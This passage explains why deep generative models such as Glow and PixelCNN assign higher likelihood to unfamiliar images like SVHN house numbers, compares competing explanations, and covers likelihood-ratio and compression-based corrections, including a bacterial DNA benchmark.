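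Even if we accept all this, the formula predicts only the direction of the gap, because it doesn't specify the values of the α's. We can roughly estimate the size with a very simple model that gives each pixel value its own bell curve, using the CIFAR-10 variances from the table. In this model, SVHN's lower variance would produce a gap of about 385 bits per image, compared with 3,300 for Glow. Most of the observed gap must come from something the simple model lacks.

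The derivation ignores the covariances between neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar values in a photograph, a pattern that a good model uses heavily. It also accounts for little of an image's content. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (2019) points out that data with the same mean and a low variance can consist of completely different images.

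### Greying the images and adding noise

If the variance explanation is right, reducing an image's variance should raise its likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this on images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN by moving every pixel value towards 128, the middle of the brightness range, which makes an image greyer without changing what it shows. The likelihood of both sets rose.

*Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) reports that changing an image's contrast shifts its likelihood under variational autoencoders too. It also shows that altering unfamiliar images can give their likelihoods the same distribution as those of familiar images, so that no likelihood threshold can separate the two. This could be a problem even if nobody is trying to fool the detector. For example, fog on a camera lens lowers contrast, so a likelihood-based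 detector might rate foggy pictures as more normal than clear ones.

Turning photographs upside down changes the scene in a way that any person would notice but leaves contrast and fine texture as they were. Morningstar and colleagues found that the likelihood from a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 separated upside-down test images from upright ones with an AUROC of 50.5%, barely better than guessing. This fits Nalisnick and colleagues' impression that the models capture low-level statistics of images and not their meaning.

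Greying reduces both the differences between neighbouring pixels and the overall variance, however, so the greying test can't show which of the two matters. Adding a little noise separates them, because it makes smooth areas rough but hardly changes the overall variance. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, added noise to SVHN images that raised their average variance per pixel value from 0.05023 to 0.05027. The noise had a standard deviation of less than two brightness levels out of 256. The noisy house numbers still had much lower variance than the CIFAR-10 images (0.06262), but their likelihood fell below that of the CIFAR-10 images.

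Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added varying amounts of noise to SVHN images and tested them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. The AUROC approached 100% once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded about 0.01, or two to three brightness levels.

Such weak noise can matter so much because neighbouring pixels are usually very similar. Suppose that, in the training images, brightness has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the difference between two neighbouring pixels has a standard deviation of 0.02. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each pixel raises the variance of brightness by 0.16% and the variance of the difference by 50%. A model that has learned how similar neighbouring pixels are will assign the noisy image a much lower likelihood, while a formula that looks at each pixel separately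 will give almost the same result as before.

The noise experiments are consistent with the general form of the second-order expansion, since the full matrix H includes the curvature along such differences. But they show that the overall variances in the table are not the main reason Glow assigns higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images. Smoothness seems to matter more, and it also affects how images rank within a single data set. Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images from highest to lowest likelihood under PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking from smallest to largest JPEG file size.

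### An ensemble that penalizes disagreement

Choi and Jang (2018), in *Generative Ensembles for Robust Anomaly Detection*, discovered the reversal independently. Their Glow had an AUROC of 7.5% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They too trained five models, but they did not simply average the likelihoods. They used the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC),

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) − variance of log p(x),

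where the mean and variance are taken over the five models. An image gets a high score only if the models give it a high likelihood and also agree on how high. The hope is that models with different random starting points will agree on familiar images, where the data constrained them, and disagree on unfamiliar ones. With this score, Choi and Jang reported an AUROC of 100% on SVHN.

They also found a case where the correction made detection worse. Single variational autoencoders trained on FashionMNIST detected random noise perfectly, but with WAIC the AUROC fell to 0%. All the models assigned noise similar, extremely low likelihoods, so WAIC barely penalized it and penalized ordinary clothing more. Retraining the autoencoders with a different balance between their two loss terms solved the problem.

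Other researchers could not reproduce WAIC's success on SVHN. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, computed WAIC with five Glows and found that the SVHN scores overlapped with or exceeded the CIFAR-10 scores. They tried the two differences they knew of in the training procedures, the optimizer and early stopping, and neither changed the result. Morningstar and colleagues, also using five models, obtained an AUROC of 14.3%.

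The size of the likelihood gap may explain why the results differ so much. In natural logarithms, which WAIC uses, 3,300 bits are about 2,290 units. If the five models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10 images, WAIC would rank the two sets correctly on average once the variance for house numbers exceeded 2,290. This variance corresponds to a standard deviation of 48 units, or only 0.02 bits per dimension. Small details of training could easily determine whether five models differ by this much. Choi and Jang, joined by Alemi in a later version of their paper, suspected that the likelihoods of SVHN images depend strongly on random starting points and settings. They also wrote that, given what was known about likelihoods, WAIC shouldn't work, and that its success called for further study.

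Nalisnick and colleagues also pointed out in their 2019 paper that a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like house numbers, even though it gives house numbers a higher density than the kind of image it does generate. They took this as a sign that one should check whether an input belongs to the model's typical set, where nearly all of its samples fall, rather than whether its density is high.

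## Competing explanations of the likelihood paradox

One explanation of the paradox is based on the typical set. A region can have a very high density and still be so small that samples almost never fall there. Other researchers attribute the paradox to errors in the models, the low entropy of simple images, or the use of density itself. They disagree about whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would still give images of house numbers a high likelihood, and so about whether better models would solve the problem.

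### High density in a small volume

Suppose an input consists of 3,072 independent numbers, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has, each drawn from a standard bell curve. The density is highest at the centre, where all the numbers are zero. But a sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of the squares of its 3,072 numbers, and those squares average 1, so samples lie about √3072, or 55, units away, nearly all between 53 and 58. The log-density at the centre is 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample (a nat, the unit of natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits).

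Samples almost never land near the centre because there is so little space there. The volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r³⁰⁷¹. From radius 27.7 to radius 55.4, the density falls by a factor of e¹¹⁵², but the shell's volume grows by a factor of 2³⁰⁷¹, or about e²¹²⁹.

The typical set consists of the inputs whose −log p(x) is close to its average, the entropy H. In this example it is a thin shell about 55 units from the centre, so the point of highest density lies outside it. An input can therefore be suspicious because its likelihood is too high. In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues turned this into a test for a batch of M inputs, which flags the batch if

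|(1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H| > ε.

They estimated H by averaging over the training images. To set ε, they drew many random batches of the same size from held-out images and chose a value that 99% of those batches stayed below.

Larger batches make detection easier because chance differences average out. If the average score of unfamiliar images differs from H by one standard deviation of single-image scores, that difference equals five standard deviations of the average score for a batch of 25. The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches that the test flagged with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

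| Model and training set | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

PixelCNN gave NotMNIST images, which show letters in various typefaces, almost exactly the same likelihoods as clothing, so no test based on its likelihoods could detect them. A Glow trained on celebrity faces had the same problem with CIFAR-10 images, whose average likelihood was even closer to H than that of held-out faces. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, add that testing inputs in batches is unrealistic for most applications, because inputs rarely arrive in groups that are either all ordinary or all unfamiliar.

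### Testing the noise of a single image

For a single input, the typicality test checks whether the likelihood is unusually far from average in either direction. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, compare this test with a newer one that doesn't use the likelihood. Their model is a continuous normalizing flow, which turns an image into noise along a smooth path, like the one described earlier for diffusion models. If the model is good, the 3,072 numbers it produces from one ordinary image should look like independent draws from a standard bell curve.

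Distance from the centre is not enough to check this. A list of 3,072 ones lies √3072 units from the centre, about as far as typical random noise, but it is clearly not random. The new method, SITN, therefore uses two other statistics. The first, the Anderson–Darling statistic, measures how far the distribution of the numbers departs from a bell curve. The second is the ratio of the standard deviation of the sequence's power across frequencies to its mean. This ratio is about 1 for independent noise and well above 1 for a repeating pattern, which concentrates the power in a few frequencies. SITN compares both statistics with their values on held-out ordinary images and uses the more unusual one as its score.

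| Training set | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, typicality | AUROC, SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

The typicality test greatly improved detection of house numbers but slightly worsened it on the other three pairs. It most strongly flagged CIFAR-10's own pictures with plain backgrounds, which also have extremely high likelihoods. SITN did better on all five pairs. On CIFAR-10 images degraded in 19 ways, such as blur and fog, its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood.

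Plain backgrounds also caused errors in SITN. The flow left visible patches in the noise where the background had been, even for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. A perfect flow would turn CIFAR-10 into perfect noise, which would almost never contain such patches, so they are fairly direct evidence that the flow models plain images incorrectly.

### Objections to the typical set

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Their example is similar to 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The typical set includes the sequences with 75 heads but excludes all heads, even though all heads is 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, times as likely as any one of those sequences. Replacing one of them with all heads gives a set that is the same size and slightly more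 probable, so small size and high probability can't justify excluding all heads.

Anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would still reasonably be suspicious, because a coin with two heads would explain the result far better. This comparison is the ratio q(x)/p(x) from the pipeline case. Rejecting the most likely sequence makes sense only with some idea of what else could have produced it.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that for every test statistic, there is some other distribution that it detects no better than chance. For instance, samples from a two-dimensional bell curve can each be moved onto a diagonal line without changing their distance from the centre. The result looks completely different, but the samples' densities under the original curve have the same distribution as before, so neither a likelihood test nor a typicality test can detect the change.

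The evidence also fits poorly with the idea that house numbers sit near the centre of the bell curve. In the ordinary Glow, house numbers got their higher likelihood from the log-determinant, not from the density of the noise. When Nalisnick and colleagues tested distance from the centre directly, they flagged only 35% of house-number batches of 25, compared with 100% for the test on the full likelihood. Such a model can still have high density in a small volume, but the simple bell curve doesn't explain where that density comes from.

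### Small errors in the model

Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the paradox to estimation error. They consider it reasonable to assume that CIFAR-10's true distribution, which covers animals and vehicles, would never produce a house number. If so, the true density of house numbers is zero, and any positive density a model assigns them is an error. A perfect model would therefore detect them perfectly.

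The mistake can be tiny. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million images, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the total probability to 10,000 unfamiliar images. Each unfamiliar image then has a probability of 1 in a million, while each of the original images has only 0.99 in a million, so the model ranks every unfamiliar image above every original one. Still, 99% of the model's samples are original images, and its average log-likelihood on them is only 0.01 nats below the best possible. With 100 unfamiliar images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough. Even a nearly perfect test score is therefore weak evidence about the density a model assigns to unfamiliar images.

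House numbers and handwritten digits could well be small sets in this sense, since far fewer combinations of pixels give a smooth image than a textured one. On this view, the typicality test works because it corrects a known error, in which the model gives smooth images too much density. Flagging unusually high likelihoods would then help whatever the true distribution looks like.

The weak point is the assumption that the two distributions don't overlap, which Zhang and colleagues admit is untestable. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2021) object that any Gaussian noise in the images would give every possible image a nonzero density. If real photographs contain such noise, a perfect model need not give house numbers zero density, though it could still give them a very low one. The objection therefore removes the guarantee without showing that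 the paradox would persist in a perfect model.

### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Estimation error alone doesn't explain why the errors favour house numbers. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for the reason inside the coupling layers of normalizing flows. Such a layer uses the part of the image that it copies, a, to shift and scale the rest, b:

b → (b + t(a)) · exp(s(a)),

where t is the shift and s the log-scale. Training favours a large s, but this also magnifies b + t(a), which moves the result away from the centre of the noise and lowers its density. The layer can avoid this only if −t(a) is an accurate prediction of b. If the typical prediction error halves, the scale can double, which gains one bit for each pixel value. The gap of 1.075 bits per dimension between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is therefore about what we would expect if Glow predicted the pixels of house numbers with half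 the error.

In a common design, a and b alternate like the squares of a checkerboard, so the network can predict each pixel from its neighbours. This works on almost any smooth image. A flow trained only on clothing also accurately predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits.

The researchers then split the images into top and bottom halves, so most neighbouring pixels were no longer available. The first layer predicted the bottom half badly, but later layers reproduced the hidden halves of digits almost perfectly. A network trained only on clothing could not do this from the visible half alone. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it.

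To make such shortcuts harder, Kirichenko and colleagues added a narrow layer to the networks, through which only a few numbers could pass. For the model trained on clothing, this lowered the likelihood of digits without changing the likelihood of clothing, which ended the reversal. This is good evidence that the architecture matters, since the training images were the same. The fix was incomplete, because a flow trained on faces still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

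Flows can represent the correct ranking. Kirichenko and colleagues trained them to raise the likelihood of one data set and lower that of another, and the flows learned to separate the two. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++ and found that the likelihood of the training distribution could stay high. Ordinary training does little to favor such solutions. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any model with bounded density, there is another with the same density on every training image and an arbitrarily high density on any finite set of other images, so both models get the same training score.

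### A reversal without a neural network

Coupling layers can't be the whole explanation, since PixelCNN has none and shows the same reversal. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) reports the reversal even without a neural network. When a single multivariate Gaussian was fitted to the pixels of CIFAR-10, its likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.02 for detecting images of house numbers.

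The same bell curve detected house numbers well when the researchers used it to predict each pixel value from the earlier ones and subtracted the prediction from the actual value. On ordinary images, the remainders should be uncorrelated, like white noise. On house numbers, remainders in the same column were still correlated, and a test for this correlation had an AUROC of 0.95. The researchers concluded that likelihood's failure to detect unfamiliar images is not clear evidence of a bad model, because the model may still contain the information needed to detect them.

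This is a fair point about the usefulness of models, but a weaker argument against estimation error. A single bell curve is a very poor model of photographs, so we can't infer from its behaviour what a perfect model would do. It also learns the kind of pixel correlations that Kirichenko and colleagues blame, and smooth images score well under it for much the same reason.

The success of such a simple test also shows how much the two sets differ in their low-level statistics. Wang and colleagues tried a harder comparison, between CIFAR-10 and the CIFAR-100 classes that don't resemble any in CIFAR-10. Both sets come from the same larger collection of photographs. Here the white-noise test on the bell curve had an AUROC of only 0.60, and likelihood had 0.56. So a method that detects house numbers may still be nearly useless for detecting a new kind of object.

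### Entropy as a limit on likelihood

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from an identity. If Q is the distribution of the unfamiliar images and p the model, then

E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ p) − H(Q).

Training keeps the divergence small for the training distribution P, but it does not affect the entropies. A perfect model gives its own data an average log-likelihood of −H(P), so a reversal occurs whenever KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q) < H(P). The earlier example of two bell curves with variances of 1 and 0.25 meets this condition. Their entropies are 1.419 and 0.726 nats, and the divergence is 0.318 nats, so the left side is 0.318 + 0.726 = 1.044, which is less than 1.419.

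We can estimate the entropy and divergence for house numbers from the 2018 scores. Glow scored 2.389 bits per dimension on SVHN when trained on CIFAR-10 and 2.057 when trained on SVHN. No model can average fewer bits than the entropy, so the entropy of SVHN is at most about 2.057 bits per dimension and the divergence is at least 0.332, or about 1,020 bits per image. If the density is fairly even across house numbers, the CIFAR-10 model would generate one at most about once in 2¹⁰²⁰ samples. The model therefore does separate house numbers from its own samples, but the likelihood doesn't show this because the low entropy of house numbers outweighs the divergence. A ratio of two models' likelihoods cancels the entropy of Q on average, which helps explain why corrections based on compression can work.

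If P and Q don't overlap, however, KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite and a perfect model would not show a reversal. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that the finite values seen in practice suggest poor model fit may be part of the problem.

The identity is also more useful for bounding the average likelihood than for explaining it. Because a divergence is never negative, high entropy rules out a high average likelihood, but low entropy doesn't guarantee one. For example, a data set containing one fixed image of random noise has zero entropy, yet Glow needed 15.8 bits per dimension to encode random images. Something else, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, has to explain why the divergence is small for house numbers and very large for the noise image.

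Kim and Yoon added noise to images of house numbers. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, or 2.56 brightness levels, has an entropy of log₂(2.56 · √(2πe)) = 3.40 bits per dimension. The noisy images have at least that much entropy, so no model can give them an average score below 3.40. Glow scores 3.46 on CIFAR-10. For any model with a similar CIFAR-10 score, good or bad, house numbers must stop scoring better than CIFAR-10 on average at about this noise level, so the result doesn't explain why clean house numbers score so well.

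Kim and Yoon also built a detector, SPEM, that adds more noise to an image the less it resembles the training images. An image-recognition network trained on ImageNet measures the resemblance, and a flow then computes the likelihood of the noisy image. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, SPEM raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.026 to 0.992. But resemblance alone scored 0.995, and it matched or beat SPEM on nine of the ten pairs of data sets. A version that discarded the image and computed the likelihood of the noise alone scored 0.994.

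When the researchers replaced the resemblance scores with deliberately weak artificial ones, SPEM did improve on them. With a flow trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, the AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.82. However, the flow's plain likelihood alone reached 0.997 on this pair. SPEM is thus good evidence that noise lowers likelihood, but most of its success on house numbers seems to come from the image-recognition network.

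### Images with fewer dimensions

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, describe how a model can assign high density to a region but almost no probability. They assume that images lie close to thin sheets with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. An image's local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from it while staying on the sheet.

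Their example is a three-dimensional model with two parts, shaped like a disc and a needle. Suppose the disc has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.0001 in the third, and the needle has 1 in one direction and 0.0001 in the other two. If only 0.1% of samples come from the needle, the density at its centre is still 10 times the density at the centre of the disc. Each additional dimension in which the disc is wide and the needle is thin would multiply the ratio by another 10,000.

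This explains why the reversal favours simple images. If the unfamiliar images had more dimensions than the training images, the region of high density would have a large volume, and the model would often generate such images. If they have fewer dimensions, the model can assign them a high density and still almost never generate one.

Kamkari and colleagues also compared digits with images generated by a flow trained on clothing. The flow assigned notably higher likelihoods to the digits. The flow is by definition a perfect model of the distribution of its own samples, so a perfect model can show the reversal, though a perfect model of real clothing might not.

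"A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox" proposes a detector that accepts an image only if both its likelihood and its estimated dimension are high. The dimension can be defined by how fast the probability inside a small ball around the image grows with the ball's radius. If the probability is spread evenly along a line, doubling the radius doubles it, and if it is spread evenly over a flat surface, doubling the radius quadruples it. The detector matched or beat earlier methods that used the same models, but Bomatter and colleagues note that estimating the dimension takes too much computation for the most flexible modern flows.

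The geometry doesn't explain why the needle lies along digits or house numbers in particular. Kamkari and colleagues point to the preference for local pixel correlations to explain this. They also describe the needle as a small region where the model departs from the true distribution, so their account fits well with the estimation error explanation.

### Density depends on coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that the trouble starts before anyone trains a model. Suppose x follows a standard bell curve with density φ(x), and let u = Φ(x) be the share of the curve that lies below x. This function is invertible, so u contains the same information as x. Its slope is φ(x), and the change-of-variables formula gives

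p(u) = φ(x) / φ(x) = 1.

The density of u is uniform between 0 and 1. The original density is about 3,000 times as high at x = 0 as at x = 4, so a perfect model of x ranks 4 as far more unusual than 0. The corresponding values, u = 0.5 and u = 0.99997, both have a density of exactly 1, so a perfect model of u ranks them equally. The typicality test doesn't help, because −log p(u) is zero everywhere. With many dimensions, we can transform each value in turn, given the earlier ones, and again get a uniform density, so even a perfect density model's ranking depends on the choice of coordinates.

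Other transformations can produce almost any ranking. For any continuous score that stays above some positive minimum, Le Lan and Dinh construct coordinates in which the density equals that score. In two or more dimensions, they can also swap an ordinary point with an outlier without changing the overall distribution. For example, rotating the inner part of a disc by half a turn, with the rotation fading to nothing at the edge, swaps opposite points in the inner part. If the density was uniform across the disc before the rotation, it stays uniform.

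The swap is also a problem for SITN. Many different flows could turn CIFAR-10 into perfect noise, and the same house-number image could look typical under one flow and strange under another. SITN's good results must therefore depend partly on which transformation the network learns.

Density can also be misleading when the data are ordinary pixel values. Le Lan and Dinh generated 15,625 pixels, most of them in various shades of black and about one in a thousand white. The white pixels stand out immediately, but their colours are so similar that their density in colour space equals that of the black ones. A test using the true density would accept the white pixels and flag a rare dark grey that people would hardly notice.

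Zhang and colleagues reply that a density of zero remains zero in any coordinates, so the argument fails if the distributions don't overlap. PixelCNN's reversal is also hard to explain this way, because the model's probabilities don't depend on coordinates. Discrete data do involve similar choices, though, such as how finely to divide the brightness scale. The argument is most convincing as a warning that "low density" and "unusual" are different concepts, even for a perfect model.

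### Testing the explanations against a known distribution

The explanations make different predictions about a perfect model of CIFAR-10:

| Explanation | Likelihood of house numbers under a perfect model |
|---|---|
| Typical set | Can be higher than that of CIFAR-10 |
| Estimation error | Zero, if the distributions don't overlap |
| Entropy | Higher on average if KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q) < H(P) |
| Intrinsic dimension | Close to zero, because the needle is an error |
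| Coordinates | High or low, depending on how we write down the image |

The typical set and entropy explanations are compatible, since both allow a perfect model to give a high density to images that it almost never generates. The estimation error explanation conflicts with them only over what the true distribution looks like. The preference for predictable pixels and the low dimension of simple images fit best with estimation error, because they describe which images the error gives too high a density and how little probability this requires.

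To decide between these views, researchers need images whose true density they know. Wang and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, treated its density as the true one, and trained two other models on 80,000 of its samples. To make unfamiliar images, they set half of the autoencoder's latent values to zero, which tends to raise the true density. One of the two models was an energy-based model, which learns a density without making it sum to one. Some energy-based models give photographs of house numbers a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, which had seemed an advantage. In this experiment, the energy-based model's densities for the familiar and unfamiliar images differed much less than the true densities did. A model may therefore give house numbers a low likelihood, as people would like, because its density is wrong.

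Zhang and colleagues treated a trained Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45. It was still better at detecting celebrity faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96, so a model that fits worse can be a better detector when distributions overlap.

Neither experiment settles the question for real photographs, because the researchers chose the true distribution and a trained Glow already has the biases under dispute. A better test would use a program that renders simple scenes and adds camera noise, with few enough settings that researchers could compute the true density of any image. If smooth, unfamiliar images had low true density but high learned density, and the gap shrank as the training set grew, estimation error would be the cause. If their true density was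 already high, better models would not remove the reversal. Comparing smooth and rough images of equal true density would separately measure the models' bias towards predictable pixels.

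## Bacterial DNA, 2019: correcting for background statistics

A system that identifies bacteria will meet unfamiliar ones all the time. Doctors who treat sepsis, for example, need to find out which bacteria are in a patient's blood. A laboratory can read short fragments of the DNA in a sample, and a classifier can assign each fragment to a known group of bacteria. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that 60–80% of sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown. An ordinary classifier has to assign these fragments to a known group, and may do so with high confidence. *TaxDistill* (2026) notes that real samples still often contain rare or new organisms that reference databases cover poorly.

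### A benchmark split by year of discovery

Ren and colleagues downloaded 11,672 bacterial genomes and used genera, groups of closely related species, as classes. The known classes were ten genera discovered before 2011, including *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*. The unknown classes were 60 genera discovered between 2011 and 2016, used for tuning, and another 60 discovered after 2016, used for the final test. In the final test, the fragments from known genera came from genomes released after 2016, so they were new to the models too.

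Each input was a string of 250 letters (A, C, G or T), about the length that sequencing machines produce. The known and unknown genera are mixed together in the bacterial family tree, so telling them apart is much harder than telling house numbers from animals.

The researchers trained an autoregressive model on fragments from the ten known genera. It predicted the next letter correctly 45% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its likelihood separated known from unknown bacteria with an AUROC of only 0.626. The scores of the two groups largely overlapped, but the ranking was not reversed as it had been with house numbers.

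The likelihood depended heavily on a fragment's GC-content, the share of its letters that are G or C. Suppose a model trained on bacteria with a GC-content of 70% uses only letter frequencies. It gives G and C a probability of 0.35 each, and A and T 0.15 each. A 250-letter fragment with 70% GC then takes 470 bits to encode and one with 40% takes 562, a difference of 92 bits. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, but related groups tend to have similar values, so an unknown genus can easily have the same GC-content as a known one. Characteristic patterns in their DNA distinguish the two, but GC-content can obscure the effect of these patterns on the total likelihood.

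### Subtracting a background model

To fix this, Ren and colleagues trained a second model, the background model, on damaged copies of the same fragments. They changed each letter to a random other letter with probability μ, the mutation rate. A rate of 10% lowers a GC-content of 70% only to about 67%, but it leaves a given ten-letter pattern intact just 35% of the time. The background model therefore learns the DNA's overall composition but much less about its patterns.

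The derivation assumes that each input consists of a background part x_B and a "semantic" part x_S, which contains the patterns specific to the known classes, and that the two parts are independent:

log p(x) = log p(x_B) + log p(x_S).

It also assumes that the main model p and the background model p_bg describe the background equally well, so that p(x_B) ≈ p_bg(x_B). The background terms then cancel when we subtract one log-likelihood from the other:

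log p(x) − log p_bg(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log p_bg(x_S).

Finally, the main model must give the patterns of known bacteria a higher probability than the background model does. The score depends only on the two total likelihoods, so nobody has to work out which letters belong to which part. A low score suggests an unknown class.

For example, suppose that in the known bacteria ATTA is usually followed by GATC. After ATTA, the main model gives each letter of GATC a probability of 0.8, and the background model gives it 0.4, because mutations often break the pattern. Everywhere else, both models use 0.35 for G and C and 0.15 for A and T. The log-likelihoods, in bits, are:

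| Fragment | Main model | Background model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTAGATC (known) | −12.2 | −16.2 | 4.0 |
| GCCGGCGC (unknown) | −12.1 | −12.1 | 0.0 |

The main model alone ranks the unknown fragment slightly higher because that fragment contains only G and C. The difference is higher for the known fragment, and all four bits of it come from the pattern.

The cancellation is exact here only because both models use the same letter frequencies. In the earlier 250-letter example, a background model trained at a mutation rate of 10% would have slightly different frequencies, and subtracting its score would reduce the effect of GC-content from 92 bits to about 13. The independence assumption is also a simplification, since a pattern rich in G and C changes the composition of the fragment that contains it. Still, Ren and colleagues found that the corrected score was roughly independent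 of GC-content on real fragments.

### Results on genomes and images

The correction raised the AUROC for unknown bacteria from 0.626 to 0.732, and to 0.755 when the researchers also penalized large weights in the background model. They tested the same method on images, using PixelCNN++. In pictures of clothing and digits, the background is the black area around the object, and the likelihood correlated strongly with the number of black pixels. The table compares AUROCs for the three tasks.

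| Method | Unknown bacteria | Digits (trained on clothing) | House numbers (trained on CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.626 | 0.089 | 0.095 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.755 | 0.994 | 0.930 |
| WAIC, 5 models | 0.628 | 0.221 | 0.146 |
| Classifier's highest class probability | 0.634 | 0.734 | 0.910 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.695 | 0.857 | 0.946 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.525 | 0.942 | 0.728 |

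The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's representation in a classifier lies from the nearest class, relative to the spread of the classes. The likelihood ratio beat all the classifier-based methods on bacteria and digits, but the ensemble was slightly better on house numbers. The classifiers had the advantage of class labels, which the likelihood ratio doesn't use.

An AUROC of 0.755 is still too low to rely on for a single fragment. A threshold that correctly classified 80% of one group misclassified 47% of the other. If 70% of the fragments in a sample came from unknown bacteria, about half of those that passed that threshold would be unknown.

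Detection was generally easier for genera that are genetically far from the known ones. *Lelliottia*, one of the closest, had an AUROC of only 0.535 with the likelihood ratio, compared with 0.866 with the ensemble. The likelihood ratio did better on *Dietzia*, with 0.796 against the ensemble's 0.306. The two methods make different mistakes, so combining them might well improve detection.

Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell original fragments from mutated ones. A perfect classifier would rank inputs the same way as the likelihood ratio, because its log-odds equal the log of that ratio plus a constant. But the trained classifier's AUROC was 0.635 on bacteria and 0.508 on house numbers. The researchers suggest that it learned features that reveal mutations but don't generalize to real outliers.

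### Tuning the mutation rate

If the mutation rate is too low, the background model is almost the same as the main model and little remains after subtraction. If it is too high, the background model learns nothing useful. Ren and colleagues tried four rates between 1% and 20% and chose the one that best detected the genera discovered between 2011 and 2016. The best rate was 20% without the weight penalty and 10% with it. Without the penalty, a rate of 1% gave an AUROC of only 0.551 on these genera.

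They then repeated the tuning with mutated copies of known fragments instead of real outliers, changing 10% of the letters. They chose 10% because bacteria of the same family share about 90% of their DNA letters on average. This led to the same settings as tuning on the real unknown genera, which suggests that the method may be tuned without examples of unknown bacteria.

### A compressor as the background model

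In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) set out to correct for the tendency of simple images to get high likelihoods, without training a second model. Across 12 image sets, the likelihood from models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of −0.9 or stronger with the size of the compressed image file. File size alone ranked house numbers and CIFAR-10 images about as badly as Glow did, with AUROCs of 0.077 and 0.083 respectively.

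Their score subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's bits per dimension:

S(x) = −(1/D) log₂ p(x) − L(x).

Here a higher score means a more suspicious image. Suppose a photograph of a dog takes 3.2 bits per dimension with the model and 4.5 with the compressor, while a house number takes 2.1 and 2.5. Subtracting the compressor's figure from the model's gives −1.3 for the dog and −0.4 for the house number, so the house number is more suspicious even though the model gives it a higher likelihood.

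This is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that encodes an image in N bits implicitly assigns it a probability of about 2^(−N), so a general-purpose compressor acts as a background model for images of every kind. With FLIF as the compressor, the score raised AUROC on house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950 for Glow and from 0.083 to 0.929 for PixelCNN++.

On CIFAR-100 the AUROC was 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with PixelCNN++. Even the Glow figure is too high, because Serrà and colleagues compared unfamiliar images with CIFAR-10's training images. CIFAR-10's own test images had an AUROC of 0.618 in the same comparison, so much of the apparent success on CIFAR-100 may reflect the difference between images the model was trained on and images it was not.

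The score has no settings to tune, but its performance depends on the choice of compressor. For a Glow model trained on images of clothing, the AUROC for detecting digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000.

### Does the background model decide which outliers are found?

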